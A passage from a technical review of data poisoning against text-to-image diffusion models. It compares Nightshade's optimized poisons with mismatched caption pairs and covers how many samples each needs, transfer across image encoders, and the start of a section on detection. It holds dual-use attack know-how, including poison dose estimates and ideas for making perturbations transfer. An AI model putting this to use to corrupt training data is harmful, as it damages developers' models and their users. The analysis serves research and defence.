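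Nightshade's perturbation is of a different type. Among the six poisons in the study, it is most similar to an encoder attack, which moves a picture's latent toward that of an unrelated picture. As a defense, Styborski and colleagues trained only on the noisiest 40% of steps and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled the real object. Without the defense, the similarity score was 0.46 after training on clean pictures and 0.10 after training on pictures poisoned with either ADM+, which raises the training loss, or the encoder attack. The defense raised the score to 0.25 for ADM+ but only to 0.12 for the encoder attack.

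The finding about low noise levels thus seems to apply poorly to perturbations like Nightshade's. A latent that has moved far toward another picture has the wrong content at every noise level, while a faint disturbance disappears under heavy noise. Consistent with this explanation, the study found that JPEG compression, which weakens perturbations, raised the encoder attack's score to 0.33, and adding the restriction to noisy steps raised it to 0.44.

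Concept poisoning probably depends on the high noise levels. Shan and colleagues note that diffusion models often generate coarse features first, such as a medium-sized animal, and then refine them into a particular animal. A perturbation that acted only at low noise might therefore spoil a dog's fur without replacing the dog with something else. However, Styborski and colleagues trained a single embedding on a few pictures, all of them poisoned, so their results may not hold when a few hundred poisons are mixed with many clean pairs and training changes the whole network.

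### How conflicting pairs damage learning

Ding and colleagues, a group that includes several of Nightshade's authors, offer a more formal account of what bad pairs do. They focus on cross-attention, the part of the diffusion network that connects words in the caption with regions of the picture. In their simplified version, captions are points in one space and pictures are points in another, and training has to learn which picture belongs to which caption. They measure how hard this is with a quantity called alignment difficulty (AD). For a training set $T$ of $N$ pairs, with pictures $x_i$ and captions $y_i$,

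$$AD(T)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i}D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

Each $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The first sum is large if pictures are far from their own captions. The second is large if similar captions come with dissimilar pictures, or the reverse. With the weight $\alpha$ set to 0.8, the first sum counts for more.

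Poisoning one concept hardly changes AD. If poisons make up a share $\rho$ of the data, AD rises by at most about $\alpha\rho$, or 0.008 when $\rho$ is 1%. In the experiments, it rose from 0.441 to 0.444. Ding and colleagues conclude that a model can learn one false association about as easily as a true one. In five models with one poisoned concept each, only 12% of the images generated for the poisoned word matched the prompt, compared with 83% for other words.

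Ding and colleagues prove that AD can rise with the number of poisoned concepts, in an idealized setting where the clean concepts are perfectly distinct. They only conjecture that high AD makes learning fail. On their account, a network that can't fit all the conflicting pairs learns a weighted average of the pictures paired with a word, and an average of several unrelated things may look like none of them. They call the result model implosion, in which even unpoisoned words produce meaningless pictures. They don't give a value of AD at which this begins.

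Ding and colleagues treat the two poisons alike in their proof. They define a poisoned pair as a caption about one concept with the latent of another, whether that latent comes from an unaltered or a perturbed image. In their proof, every poisoned pair has an image-text distance of 1 and every clean pair has a distance of 0.

Their experiments, however, show a difference. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisons for each targeted concept. They made the mismatched pairs by putting captions about C on pictures generated with the prompt "a photo of A". They made the optimized poisons by perturbing pictures of C toward pictures of A with Nightshade's public code. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the perturbation, because the mismatched pairs also use typical, generated pictures of A.

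| Concepts poisoned | AD, mismatched pairs | AD, optimized poisons | Correct pictures for poisoned words, mismatched pairs | Correct pictures for poisoned words, optimized poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.470 | 0.446 | 64% | 81% |
| 250 | 0.515 | 0.453 | 43% | 60% |
| 500 | 0.592 | 0.465 | 37% | 58% |

The optimized poisons did less damage in all three cases, as one would expect if their latents only partly matched those of A. The test has some weaknesses as a measure of potency for a single concept, because with so many poisoned concepts, some of the damage comes from conflicts among them. The researchers also counted a picture as correct if its CLIP score for the prompt exceeded 0.236, and did not check whether the wrong pictures showed A.

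Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower AD of optimized poisons. But they calculated AD with CLIP, whose image encoder is not used to train the diffusion network and still encodes a perturbed picture of a dog as a dog. A poison with a perfect latent match would also have a low AD by this measure, but it would have exactly the same effect on training as the mismatched pair.

In their own results, optimized poisons for 500 concepts had a slightly lower AD than mismatched pairs for 100 concepts (0.465 against 0.470) but did more damage. Across all tested words, 57% of pictures were correct with the optimized poisons, against 65% with the mismatched pairs. AD calculated with CLIP thus seems to underestimate what optimized poisons do to a model. An incomplete latent match is a more direct explanation for the weaker effect of optimized poisons.

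The framework can't settle the variance argument either, because Ding and colleagues derive the limit for a single concept by assuming that the poisoned pictures vary about as much as the clean pictures they replace. This assumption rules out the uniformity that is supposed to make Nightshade potent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Awakening the Hydra*, 2026) adopt the alignment view and describe implosion in terms of gradients. When several attackers tie the same word to different things, their gradients conflict, and the network's attention to different words becomes entangled. The variance argument relies on the same mechanism, since poisons that push the model in the same direction reinforce each other. If one group of attackers turned "dog" into a cat and another turned it into a toaster, they would partly cancel each other's work, although both would still push the model away from dogs.

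Wang and colleagues want to avoid implosion, so that many planted associations can coexist in a working model. Their attackers have access to the model's weights and use trigger words selected by a search to interfere with one another as little as possible. They also train on clean examples to preserve normal behavior. With eight attackers and 500 planted associations, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time, and the model still handled clean prompts well. The damage therefore depends on how much the associations conflict as well as on how many there are. People who can only publish image-caption pairs can't control training this way, but they can agree on one destination concept for each word, whether they use false captions or perturbed pictures.

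## Training experiments on how many samples each poison needs

The most direct comparison of the two poisons is in *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the first version of the Nightshade paper. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attacked four models with each poison and counted how many samples it took to corrupt a single concept.

### The head-to-head comparison

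The researchers trained one of the four models, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of 3.3 million captioned web images. Each training run took eight days on an A100, a data-center graphics card. They updated the other three, the existing open models Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, with new pairs from LAION-5B. The main text gives 100,000 pairs for each update, but an appendix gives 50,000. If the appendix is right, the poisons made up twice as large a share of the new data as the main text implies.

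The attacks covered all 121 objects and art styles on the researchers' list. The researchers computed the optimized poisons' perturbations on a clean copy of the target model, so the results show the best case for Nightshade, in which the attacker uses the same image encoder as the target.

| Model | Poison | Samples per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Mismatched pairs | 500 | 77% (classifier), 82% (human raters) |
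| Trained from scratch | Mismatched pairs | 1,000 | 92% (classifier), 98% (human raters) |
| Three updated models | Mismatched pairs | 750 | 85% (both) |
| Three updated models | Mismatched pairs | 1,000 | Over 90% |
| All four | Nightshade | 50 | 70–80% |
| All four | Nightshade | 200 | Over 84% |

Shan and colleagues conclude that Nightshade succeeds with about 100 samples, less than 20% of what the simple mismatched-caption attack needs. The size of the reduction depends on the success rate used for the comparison. On the model trained from scratch, 50 Nightshade poisons did about as well as 500 mismatched pairs, a tenfold reduction. On the updated models, it took 200 Nightshade poisons to match 750 mismatched pairs, a little less than a fourfold reduction. Nightshade's success rate climbs quickly at first and then levels off as poisons are added, so its advantage is smaller when an attacker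 needs a very high success rate.

### What counts as success

For each concept C, the researchers generated 1,000 images with a plain prompt such as "a photo of dog", changing only the random seed. A classifier based on CLIP then assigned each image to one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. An image counted as a success for the attack if the classifier chose anything other than C. The classifier also does this for some images from clean models, so an attack that did nothing would still score up to 8%.

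The researchers also recruited 185 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person rated on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described each of 20 images, and the two lowest ratings counted as success for the poison. Spread over four models and 121 concepts, the 3,700 ratings would come to seven or eight for each combination of model and concept, before dividing them further by the number of poisons. The human success rates are therefore useful as averages but not very informative about any one concept.

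Both measures are flawed because they count any output that is not C as a success. If an attacker wants "dog" to produce cats, a toaster or a meaningless smear of color counts as much as a cat, so the rates don't show how often the model drew a cat.

The success rate can also miss damage. Some images that the classifier accepted as dogs were badly malformed, including one with six legs. Of the images that passed as correct, participants found only 40% usable after 25 Nightshade poisons and 20% after 50. An artist who wants scraped images to damage the models trained on them may therefore do more harm than the success rate suggests. The rate probably overstates success for someone who specifically wants the model to produce cats.

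There is some evidence that the models learned to draw the destination concept, A. Sample images from SDXL showed A once the researchers added 100 or more Nightshade poisons. They also looked at cross-attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that the model connects with a word. After 200 poisons, the map for "hat" in Stable Diffusion 2 highlighted a banana, and the map for "handbag" highlighted a fork. Ding and colleagues got a similar result when they put 200 poisons into 20,000 fine-tuning pairs to turn "bird" into a chandelier. A model in which they poisoned "fish" instead still drew birds normally. These are all selected examples, however, and they don't give the proportion of images that showed A.

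The flaw matters more when researchers poison many concepts in one model, because the whole model can deteriorate. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues poisoned 100 concepts in SDXL with 40 mismatched pairs each, in a training set of 50,000. Only 55.8% of images for the poisoned words matched their prompts, compared with 88.2% for the original model. A "not C" measure would count the other 44% as successful attacks. But the match rate for unpoisoned words was almost the same, at 56.5%. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the match rates were 85.0% for poisoned words and 85.4% for unpoisoned ones. The mismatched pairs had damaged both models in general, with almost no effect specific to the poisoned words. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate for other words in the same model.

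### The 2% rule

To succeed more than 90% of the time, Nightshade needed on average 2% as many poisons as there were related clean pairs. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the average concept had 2,260 such pairs, so the attack should take

$$0.02 \times 2{,}260 \approx 45 \text{ poisons}$$

By comparison, the 1,000 mismatched pairs that reached 92% on the same model are equal to 44% of the number of related clean pairs. Taken literally, these figures would mean that optimized poisons need 1/22 as many samples.

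The figure of 45 doesn't fit well with the main results, in which 50 poisons reached only 70–80%. One explanation is that the 2% is an average over concepts with very different numbers of clean pairs. If concepts with many clean pairs need a smaller percentage, the rule underestimates how many poisons a typical concept in the original dataset needs. The measured range of 50 to 200 poisons is a safer guide for this model.

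The rule also fails for the updated models. Their original training data had an average of 986,000 related clean pairs per concept, so 2% would be nearly 20,000 poisons, but about 100 Nightshade poisons were enough. Clean pairs from earlier training evidently counteract poisons much less than clean pairs in the current run do.

The updated models do seem to resist poisoning somewhat better than the model trained from scratch. If the 100,000 new pairs had the same mix of subjects as the original data, about 160 of them would be related to the average concept, and an attacker's 1,000 mismatched pairs would outnumber those clean pairs by six to one. In the model trained from scratch, 1,000 mismatched pairs did equally well even though the related clean pairs outnumbered them by more than two to one. The difference is probably due to what the updated models had already learned about the concept.

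For training from scratch on a large dataset, the 2% rule gives far more than 100 poison samples. Shan and colleagues measured how common various concepts are in LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million pairs. The last two columns below show what their percentages and the 2% rule give for the whole dataset.

| Concept | Share of pairs related to it | Related pairs | Nightshade poisons at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
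| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19,680,000 | 393,600 |

At 94 seconds per image, one graphics card would need about two weeks to make the poisons for "dragon" and more than a year for "portrait". These figures show only the rough scale, because they extrapolate far beyond the 1-million-pair model used to measure the rule. The order of the concepts is better supported. In a test of mismatched pairs on 15 objects, rarer concepts were easier to corrupt, and the number of related pairs predicted the difficulty better than the frequency of the word itself.

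### What causes the saving

The head-to-head comparison can't separate the effect of the perturbation from the effects of Nightshade's focused captions and generated anchors. Under the variance argument, only the captions and anchors reduce the number of poison samples needed.

A variant of Nightshade partly tests whether altering a picture's features is enough to make a poison potent. When the poisons used Glaze's perturbation method, the attack needed about 800 samples, roughly as many as with ordinary mismatched pairs. Glaze's optimization is almost the same as Nightshade's, so the variant should have needed far fewer samples if altered features were enough. The largest difference is the anchor, which in Glaze is a restyled copy of the original picture. The result suggests that Nightshade's potency comes from what the poison imitates, along with the choice of captions, but it can't separate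 these two influences. A restyled copy is also a poor anchor for turning a dog into a cat.

A better test would use the intermediate design, which pairs focused captions about dogs with unperturbed generated pictures of typical cats. Shan and colleagues write that the perturbation avoids detection "while providing the same poison effect". If so, the unperturbed pairs should need about as few samples as Nightshade does. No published study appears to have counted how many they need.

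The closest available evidence is a comparison by Ding and colleagues, in which mismatched pairs with generated pictures did more damage than optimized poisons. The Nightshade paper found the opposite. Ding and colleagues treat mismatched pairs as the standard to aim for, and propose choosing better destination concepts and starting images so that the potency of optimized poisons "can further approach that of dirty-label attacks".

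Mismatched pairs were less effective than Nightshade when they used existing images but more effective when they used generated ones. This difference would be easiest to explain if generated images account for much of the reduction in samples that Nightshade achieves. But the experiments also differ in how many concepts they poisoned at once, how they measured damage and which version of Nightshade they used.

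Their results also cast some doubt on how well Nightshade's sample counts carry over to other conditions. Forty poisons in 50,000 pairs is 0.08%, a higher share than 50 poisons in an update of 100,000 (0.05%). Yet at that higher share, with 100 poisoned concepts, 81% of the images for poisoned words still matched their prompts, whereas Shan and colleagues reported failure on 70–80% of images with 50 poisons. The CLIP score may be a more lenient test than the classifier, and the public code may make weaker poisons. Whatever the cause, 50 samples may not be enough for people who use the public code.

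### Mismatched pairs in smaller training sets

Wu and colleagues later used ordinary mismatched pairs as a control in a study of attacks on captioning models. They updated three text-to-image models with 12,500 pairs each, poisoning 25 concepts with 125 mismatched pairs per concept. The success rate was 85% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX, the newest and largest of the three. Shan and colleagues had needed 750 to 1,000 mismatched pairs for similar results. At first glance, this suggests that ordinary mismatched pairs are nearly as efficient as Nightshade.

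The difference mostly disappears when one compares shares of the training data:

$$\frac{125}{12{,}500} = \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} = 1\%$$

At this share, Shan and colleagues reported a success rate above 90%, in the middle of the range that Wu and colleagues found. The raw count of mismatched pairs fell to one-eighth in two years mainly because the training set was one-eighth the size, rather than because each pair had become more potent.

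| Experiment | Model | Mismatched pairs per concept | All training pairs | Share | Images that failed to show C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Trained from scratch | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 77% |
| Shan and colleagues | Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 92% |
| Shan and colleagues | Three updated models | 750 | 100,000 | 0.75% | 85% |
| Shan and colleagues | Three updated models | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | Over 90% |
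| Wu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 125 | 12,500 | 1% | 85% |
| Wu and colleagues | SDXL | 125 | 12,500 | 1% | 93% |
| Wu and colleagues | FLUX | 125 | 12,500 | 1% | 100% |
| Ding and colleagues | Model trained on ImageNet | 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 99% |

The last row comes from a smaller experiment by Ding and colleagues. They trained a model on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled pictures, and then updated it with 5,000 pairs, including 50 mismatched pairs for each of ten classes. After the update, a classifier recognized the right class in 1.3% of the images generated for those classes, compared with 73.5% for the original model. The update seems to have contained no correct pairs for the poisoned classes, which would have made the attack easier.

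Shares are a better basis for comparison than raw counts, but the share needed for a given effect varies between models. A share of 0.1% in the model trained from scratch had about the same effect as 1% in the updated models. The effect also depends on the number of correct pairs for the concept and the amount of training.

Wu and colleagues trained their models for 5,000 steps on 12,500 pairs. Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained in batches of 256, saw each pair about 100 times (5,000 × 256 / 12,500 = 102). SDXL used smaller batches and saw each pair about 51 times, and FLUX about 26 times. A developer who makes a single pass through a large collection trains on each poison only once. Results from small, heavily repeated training sets may therefore overstate the effect of the same number of poisons in a single pass.

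The mismatched pairs also had other advantages in this experiment. The 25 attacks together made up a quarter of the training data, enough to risk damaging the model as a whole. The pictures were real photographs, but Wu and colleagues chose ones that a CLIP model matched to A with a confidence above 0.99. This makes the pairs better than carelessly chosen ones, though they still lack Nightshade's generated anchors. The experiment didn't include carelessly chosen pairs, so it can't show how much the selection helped.

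It used the same flawed definition of success as the Nightshade paper, with a CLIP classifier that chose among 100 concepts. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 model scored 9%. Each result is based on only 250 images, 10 for each concept, so random variation between images could shift a score by about two percentage points either way. The researchers noticed that the poisoned models often generated the destination concept, but did not report how often.

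The study also measured how the success rate varied with the number of poison samples, but only for pairs whose images also carried a perturbation meant to fool a captioning model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate was 58% with 25 samples, 82% with 50, 87% with 75, 89% with 100 and 95% with 125. Nightshade achieved a similar rate of 70–80% with 50 samples, but those were 50 among 100,000 pairs rather than 12,500, or 0.05% of the data rather than 0.4%.

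The curve also suggests that a perturbation can sometimes make a poison more potent. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the plain mismatched pairs reached an 85% success rate with 125 samples, a level the perturbed pairs would reach with about 65. Wu and colleagues found that the perturbed images caused a higher training loss and suggest that this led to larger weight updates. The perturbation was not designed to imitate an anchor in the diffusion model's image encoder, so the theoretical limit on Nightshade's perturbation doesn't apply to it. The benefit did not extend to the larger models, where the perturbed pairs scored 94% to the plain pairs' 93% on SDXL and 99% to their 100% on FLUX. But these success rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference to show.

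Wu and colleagues also used the same perturbed pairs to train a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from scratch. The training set had about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisons for each of 25 concepts, and the attack had a success rate of 97%. The poisons for each concept made up 0.1% of the training set, the same share at which the mismatched pairs in the Nightshade paper reached 92%. The similar rates make it more plausible that a few hundred mismatched pairs can corrupt a concept in a model of this size. Wu and colleagues trained only one such model because each run took ten days.

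Mismatched pairs don't always outweigh a larger number of correct ones. Ding and colleagues trained small models from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each poisoned class had 3,000 mismatched pairs and 5,000 correct ones. A model that simply reproduced these proportions would get 37.5% of its images for that class wrong. With two classes poisoned, only 20% of the images for those classes were wrong, but with six poisoned, 66% were. In the Nightshade paper, 500 mismatched pairs against 2,260 related clean ones made 77% of images wrong. Ding and colleagues warn, however, that accuracy varies a lot among the ten classes, and they used bare class names as captions.

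### Who has repeated the experiments

All of these sample counts come from one research group at the University of Chicago, and Ding and Wu both co-wrote the published Nightshade paper. As of late 2026, no outside team appears to have published a replication of the head-to-head comparison. *LightShed*, by researchers at other universities, studied Nightshade images, but it tested whether a developer could detect and clean them, not how many it takes to poison a model.

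The evidence that mismatched pairs can corrupt a concept is stronger than the evidence for Nightshade's efficiency. Three studies by the group found such corruption in models ranging from Stable Diffusion 2 to FLUX. The claim that about 100 optimized poisons are enough depends mainly on the Nightshade experiments, and the group's later work with the public code found a weaker effect.

Repeating the full experiment at a single dose would take 968 days on one A100 if each of the 121 concepts had its own model trained from scratch. The missing comparison, between Nightshade's poisons and its generated, unperturbed anchor images, would take much less computing. Wu and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 1.2 days on one A100, so a small team could run this comparison at several doses in a few weeks.

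## Experiments on transfer between model architectures

In the main Nightshade experiments, the attacker had a clean copy of the model under attack. Real attackers often don't know which model will train on their images, or can't get a copy of it. This doesn't matter for mismatched pairs, because their captions are wrong for any model that trains on them. They corrupted FLUX at least as easily as the older Stable Diffusion models. A perturbation, however, is computed for one image encoder and has to work on the victim model's encoder too.

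### Poisons made on one model and used on another

Shan and colleagues tested transfer with the same four models. They made 200 poisons per concept with one model, trained another on them, and used the CLIP classifier to measure how often the second model failed to draw C.

| Model used to make the poisons | Victim trained from scratch | Victim Stable Diffusion 2 | Victim SDXL | Victim DeepFloyd |
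|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The success rate was 87–96% when the surrogate and the victim were the same model and 72–90% when they differed. The average fell from 91% to about 83%, which Shan and colleagues describe as strong transferability.

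The loss looks larger when measured in samples, because the success rate levels off as poisons are added. Poisons from the other three models had success rates of 72–80% on SDXL. In the main experiments, 50 poisons made on the victim's own model reached 70–80%. By this rough comparison, 200 transferred poisons were as effective as about 50 matched ones. Transferred poisons still required fewer samples than mismatched pairs, 750 of which reached 85% on the updated models, but the reduction was less than fourfold.

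Small differences in the table may not mean much. With 200 poisons made and used on SDXL, the attack scored 91% here but 96% in the paper's experiment on how poisoning spreads to related words. The table also can't show whether a partly transferred perturbation spoils the images of dogs without producing cats.

### Why SDXL made the best surrogate

Poisons made on SDXL lost very little effectiveness on the other updated models. They scored 85% on Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 87% for that model's own poisons, and 90% on DeepFloyd, the same as DeepFloyd's own poisons. Shan and colleagues suggest that SDXL extracts image features that generalize more widely because it is the better model. They cite earlier work that found the same pattern, including their own on face recognition.

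However, the perturbation depends on the image encoder, which changed less than the parts responsible for most of SDXL's improvement. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a main network about three times the size of its predecessor's and a second text encoder, neither of which is used to compute the perturbation. The developers kept the original autoencoder design and retrained it from scratch, with batches of 256 pictures instead of 9. The new autoencoder reconstructs pictures only slightly more accurately than Stable Diffusion 2's, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 24.7 decibels against 24.5.

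The anchors could be another reason, since a better model presumably generates more convincing cats. Poisons made with the model trained from scratch on only 1 million pairs transferred worst, which is consistent with this explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compute perturbations on an older encoder but take the anchors from SDXL. If the anchors are the reason, attackers using mismatched pairs could get the same benefit by using SDXL's pictures directly.

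### A conflicting statement in 2025

Wu and colleagues were later much less optimistic about transfer, writing that clean-label poisons made for one model "are likely to have low impact on other models". Four of the six researchers had also worked on Nightshade.

They don't cite any new measurements for this claim. They reason that an attacker has to know the feature space of the model being trained to compute an effective perturbation. The claim is part of their case for a different attack, which fools the captioner into writing a false caption and so creates a mismatched pair. They tested that attack and ordinary mismatched pairs on several diffusion models, but did not test Nightshade's poisons on any. They measured transfer only for perturbations aimed at captioners. Their claim is therefore an informed prediction, and it doesn't overturn the results from 2024.

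The two positions are compatible if the models in the Nightshade test were similar despite their different names. For an optimized poison, two models differ in a relevant way only if their image encoders differ.

### How different the encoders are

| Model | What the main network trains on | Origin of the image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x | Latents with 4 channels | One shared encoder |
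| SDXL | Latents with 4 channels | Same design, trained again from scratch |
| DeepFloyd | Pixels | No latent encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Latents with 16 channels | New autoencoder |
| FLUX.1 | Latents with 16 channels | New autoencoder, trained from scratch |

A channel is one of the numbers that a latent holds at each position of its grid. According to Podell and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same autoencoder as the first version, except that the developers trained the decoder further. Computing a perturbation does not use the decoder.

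Two models with the same main network can have different encoders. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) trained the main network of Stable Diffusion 2 once with its usual autoencoder and once with SDXL's, and the model with SDXL's autoencoder did better on every measure. A perturbation made for the usual encoder would have to transfer to SDXL's encoder to affect that model.

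Nightshade's table has twelve combinations of two different models. Six involve DeepFloyd, and two pair Stable Diffusion 2 with the model trained from scratch. That model uses the configuration of Rombach and colleagues, so its encoder may be close or identical to that of Stable Diffusion 2. The remaining four pair SDXL with one of the other two latent models, so they clearly involve two different latent encoders. Poisons made on SDXL scored 85% and 90% on those two models, while poisons made on those models scored 72% and 78% on SDXL. Even these four combinations are a fairly easy test, since SDXL's encoder has the same design as the older encoder.

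### A separate test on SDXL

Styborski and colleagues got a very different result for transfer to SDXL. They computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used the altered pictures for textual inversion on other models. The table compares their encoder attack, which is the most similar to Nightshade's perturbation, with ADM+, which targets the diffusion network. The scores again measure similarity to the real object, so a low score means the poison worked.

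| Model used for textual inversion | Encoder compared with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Clean pictures | Encoder attack | ADM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, predicting noise | Same | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, predicting velocity | Same | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| SDXL | Retrained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The encoder attack worked on both versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, including one that predicts velocity, a combination of the noise and the clean latent. ADM+ had little effect on that version. An attack on the encoder thus seems to work even when the main network learns to predict something different, as long as the encoder stays the same. The encoder attack also lowered the score from 0.21 to 0.07 on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had converted to a form of flow matching.

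On SDXL, the encoder attack had little effect. Some of the difference between 0.35 and 0.30 may be chance, since pictures poisoned with ADM+ scored slightly higher than clean ones.

Styborski and colleagues are unsure why the poisons failed on SDXL, but the retrained encoder is a likely reason. Their tests of two cleaning methods give this explanation some support. One method adds noise to each picture and removes it with a diffusion model. On SDXL, this made the encoder attack stronger, with the score falling from 0.30 to 0.16, while clean pictures treated the same way scored 0.33. If the cleaning model used the older encoder, it would have turned the altered latents into visibly altered pixels, which would affect any encoder. Cleaning with a model that works on pixels did not have this effect, with the encoder attack scoring 0.22 and clean pictures 0.25.

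These results fit the prediction by Wu and colleagues better than the 78% that Nightshade's poisons scored when transferred from Stable Diffusion 2 to SDXL. Both experiments used the same two encoders, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 share one. However, textual inversion trains a single embedding rather than the whole network, and the researchers limited visible changes differently. But every training picture in the textual inversion test was poisoned, which should have made even a weak effect easier to see.

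Researchers could investigate much of this disagreement without training a model. They could run Nightshade images through both encoders and measure how far each image's latent moves toward the anchor image's latent. If the number of poisons needed is inversely proportional to that movement, the roughly fourfold loss on SDXL means that its latents should move about a quarter as far as they do with poisons made on SDXL. If they hardly move, that would suggest that something other than the perturbation caused many of the failures on SDXL.

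### DeepFloyd and models that work on pixels

DeepFloyd is the most different of the four models. Its main networks remove noise directly from pixels, so in theory a Nightshade image should train it to generate a dog.

In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) compared how well latent and pixel-space models resist perturbations. They optimized the perturbations on the model being attacked, which is the best case for an attacker, to raise its error in estimating noise. They then had the model edit the perturbed pictures by adding some noise and removing it. The table gives the quality of the edits as FID, a measure of how much a set of images differs from a reference set (lower is better). The results are for the largest perturbations, which could change each color value by up to 16 on a scale of 255.

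| Model | Works on | FID, clean pictures | FID, perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 226 |
| DiT | Latents | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

The perturbations badly damaged the edits made by both latent models but barely affected those made by the pixel-space models. Two more advanced attacks also failed on pixel-space models. DiT, one of the latent models, uses a transformer as its main network, as do Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so a transformer does not by itself protect a latent model.

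Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the encoder, which can amplify a small change in the pixels about tenfold in the latent. A pixel-space model receives only the small change, mixed with random noise of the kind it has learned to remove. Two later studies support this explanation. *CAT* (2025) found that nine types of protective perturbation all distorted latents more than random noise of the same size did. In small experiments, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) applied perturbations directly to the latents, bypassing the encoder, and the attack became much weaker.

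Pixel-space models may still have weaknesses of their own. *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (2026) cites *Pixel is not a barrier* (2025), in which Shih and colleagues presented an attack designed for these models. It is an evasion attack, which misleads a trained model instead of corrupting its training.

The success rates of 79–90% on DeepFloyd are hard to reconcile with this evidence. DeepFloyd's first stage generates a 64×64-pixel image, which later stages enlarge. If a developer shrinks a 512×512 poison to that size, each remaining pixel replaces 64 original ones, so much of any fine pattern averages out. Yet poisons made on Stable Diffusion 2 succeeded more often on DeepFloyd (86%) than on SDXL (78%), even though SDXL's encoder has the same design as Stable Diffusion 2's.

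The Nightshade paper leaves out some details that might explain this. Shan and colleagues define the perturbation in terms of the attacker's image feature extractor, but don't say what they used as the extractor for DeepFloyd. They also cite DeepFloyd as an example of latent diffusion and don't say which of its stages they trained.

Xue and Chen used already trained models to edit perturbed pictures and did not train models on them, so their tests don't refute the result. A model could learn a weak pattern during training even if the pattern has no visible effect on an edit. But a pixel-space model that learned the pattern should draw dogs with a faint texture, and it isn't clear why it would stop drawing dogs.

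The update itself might have caused some of the failures. Shan and colleagues report that clean models failed on fewer than 8% of images, but it is unclear whether they measured this before or after updating the models on new data. A useful control would update DeepFloyd on the same data with unperturbed versions of the 200 dog pictures. If the model still often failed to draw dogs, the perturbation could not be the cause, and the other success rates in the table would need the same check. Until someone runs this control, the DeepFloyd results are weak evidence that Nightshade works on pixel-space models.

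### Newer encoders

Newer latent models differ more from the attacker's usual surrogates than SDXL does. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes an autoencoder with 16 channels. The older encoders compress the 192 color values in an 8×8 block of pixels to 4 numbers, while the new one compresses them to 16, so the latent keeps more detail. In the developers' tests, reconstructed images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.6 decibels with 16 channels and 25.1 with 4.

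The developers of FLUX.1 have not published a technical description of the model. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked out its design from the public code and describes a 16-channel autoencoder trained from scratch.

These changes could make optimized poisons less effective even when the attacker has the right encoder, because the perturbation would have to match more detail of the anchor within the same visibility budget. Training still can't correct an encoder's flaws, though. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 kept the encoder fixed and computed all the latents once, before training. An encoder's vulnerability also depends on how its developers trained it. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) presents an autoencoder trained to resist small pixel changes, which withstood perturbations from Glaze and from Mist, another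 tool for protecting art.

As of late 2026, no published test of Nightshade-type poisons on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or any other transformer-based text-to-image model is known. This leaves untested both transfer to current architectures and the easier case in which the attacker computes the perturbation on the victim's own 16-channel encoder. Of the two poisons, only mismatched pairs have a demonstrated effect on such a model.

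An attacker who expects developers to build on FLUX can download its encoder, so the poison would not need to transfer. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model could compute each perturbation on several encoders at once, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with image classifiers. Adding encoders would take more computing time, and a single small change to the picture would have to work against all of them, so the poison might be less effective on each.

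## Detection tests on the two poisons

To remove poisons before training, a developer has to look for captions that don't fit their pictures to find mismatched pairs, and for computed patterns in the pixels to find optimized poisons. A filter that compares captions with pictures may therefore miss optimized poisons, and one that searches for pixel patterns will miss mismatched pairs.

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisons that a filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are poisons. In symbols,

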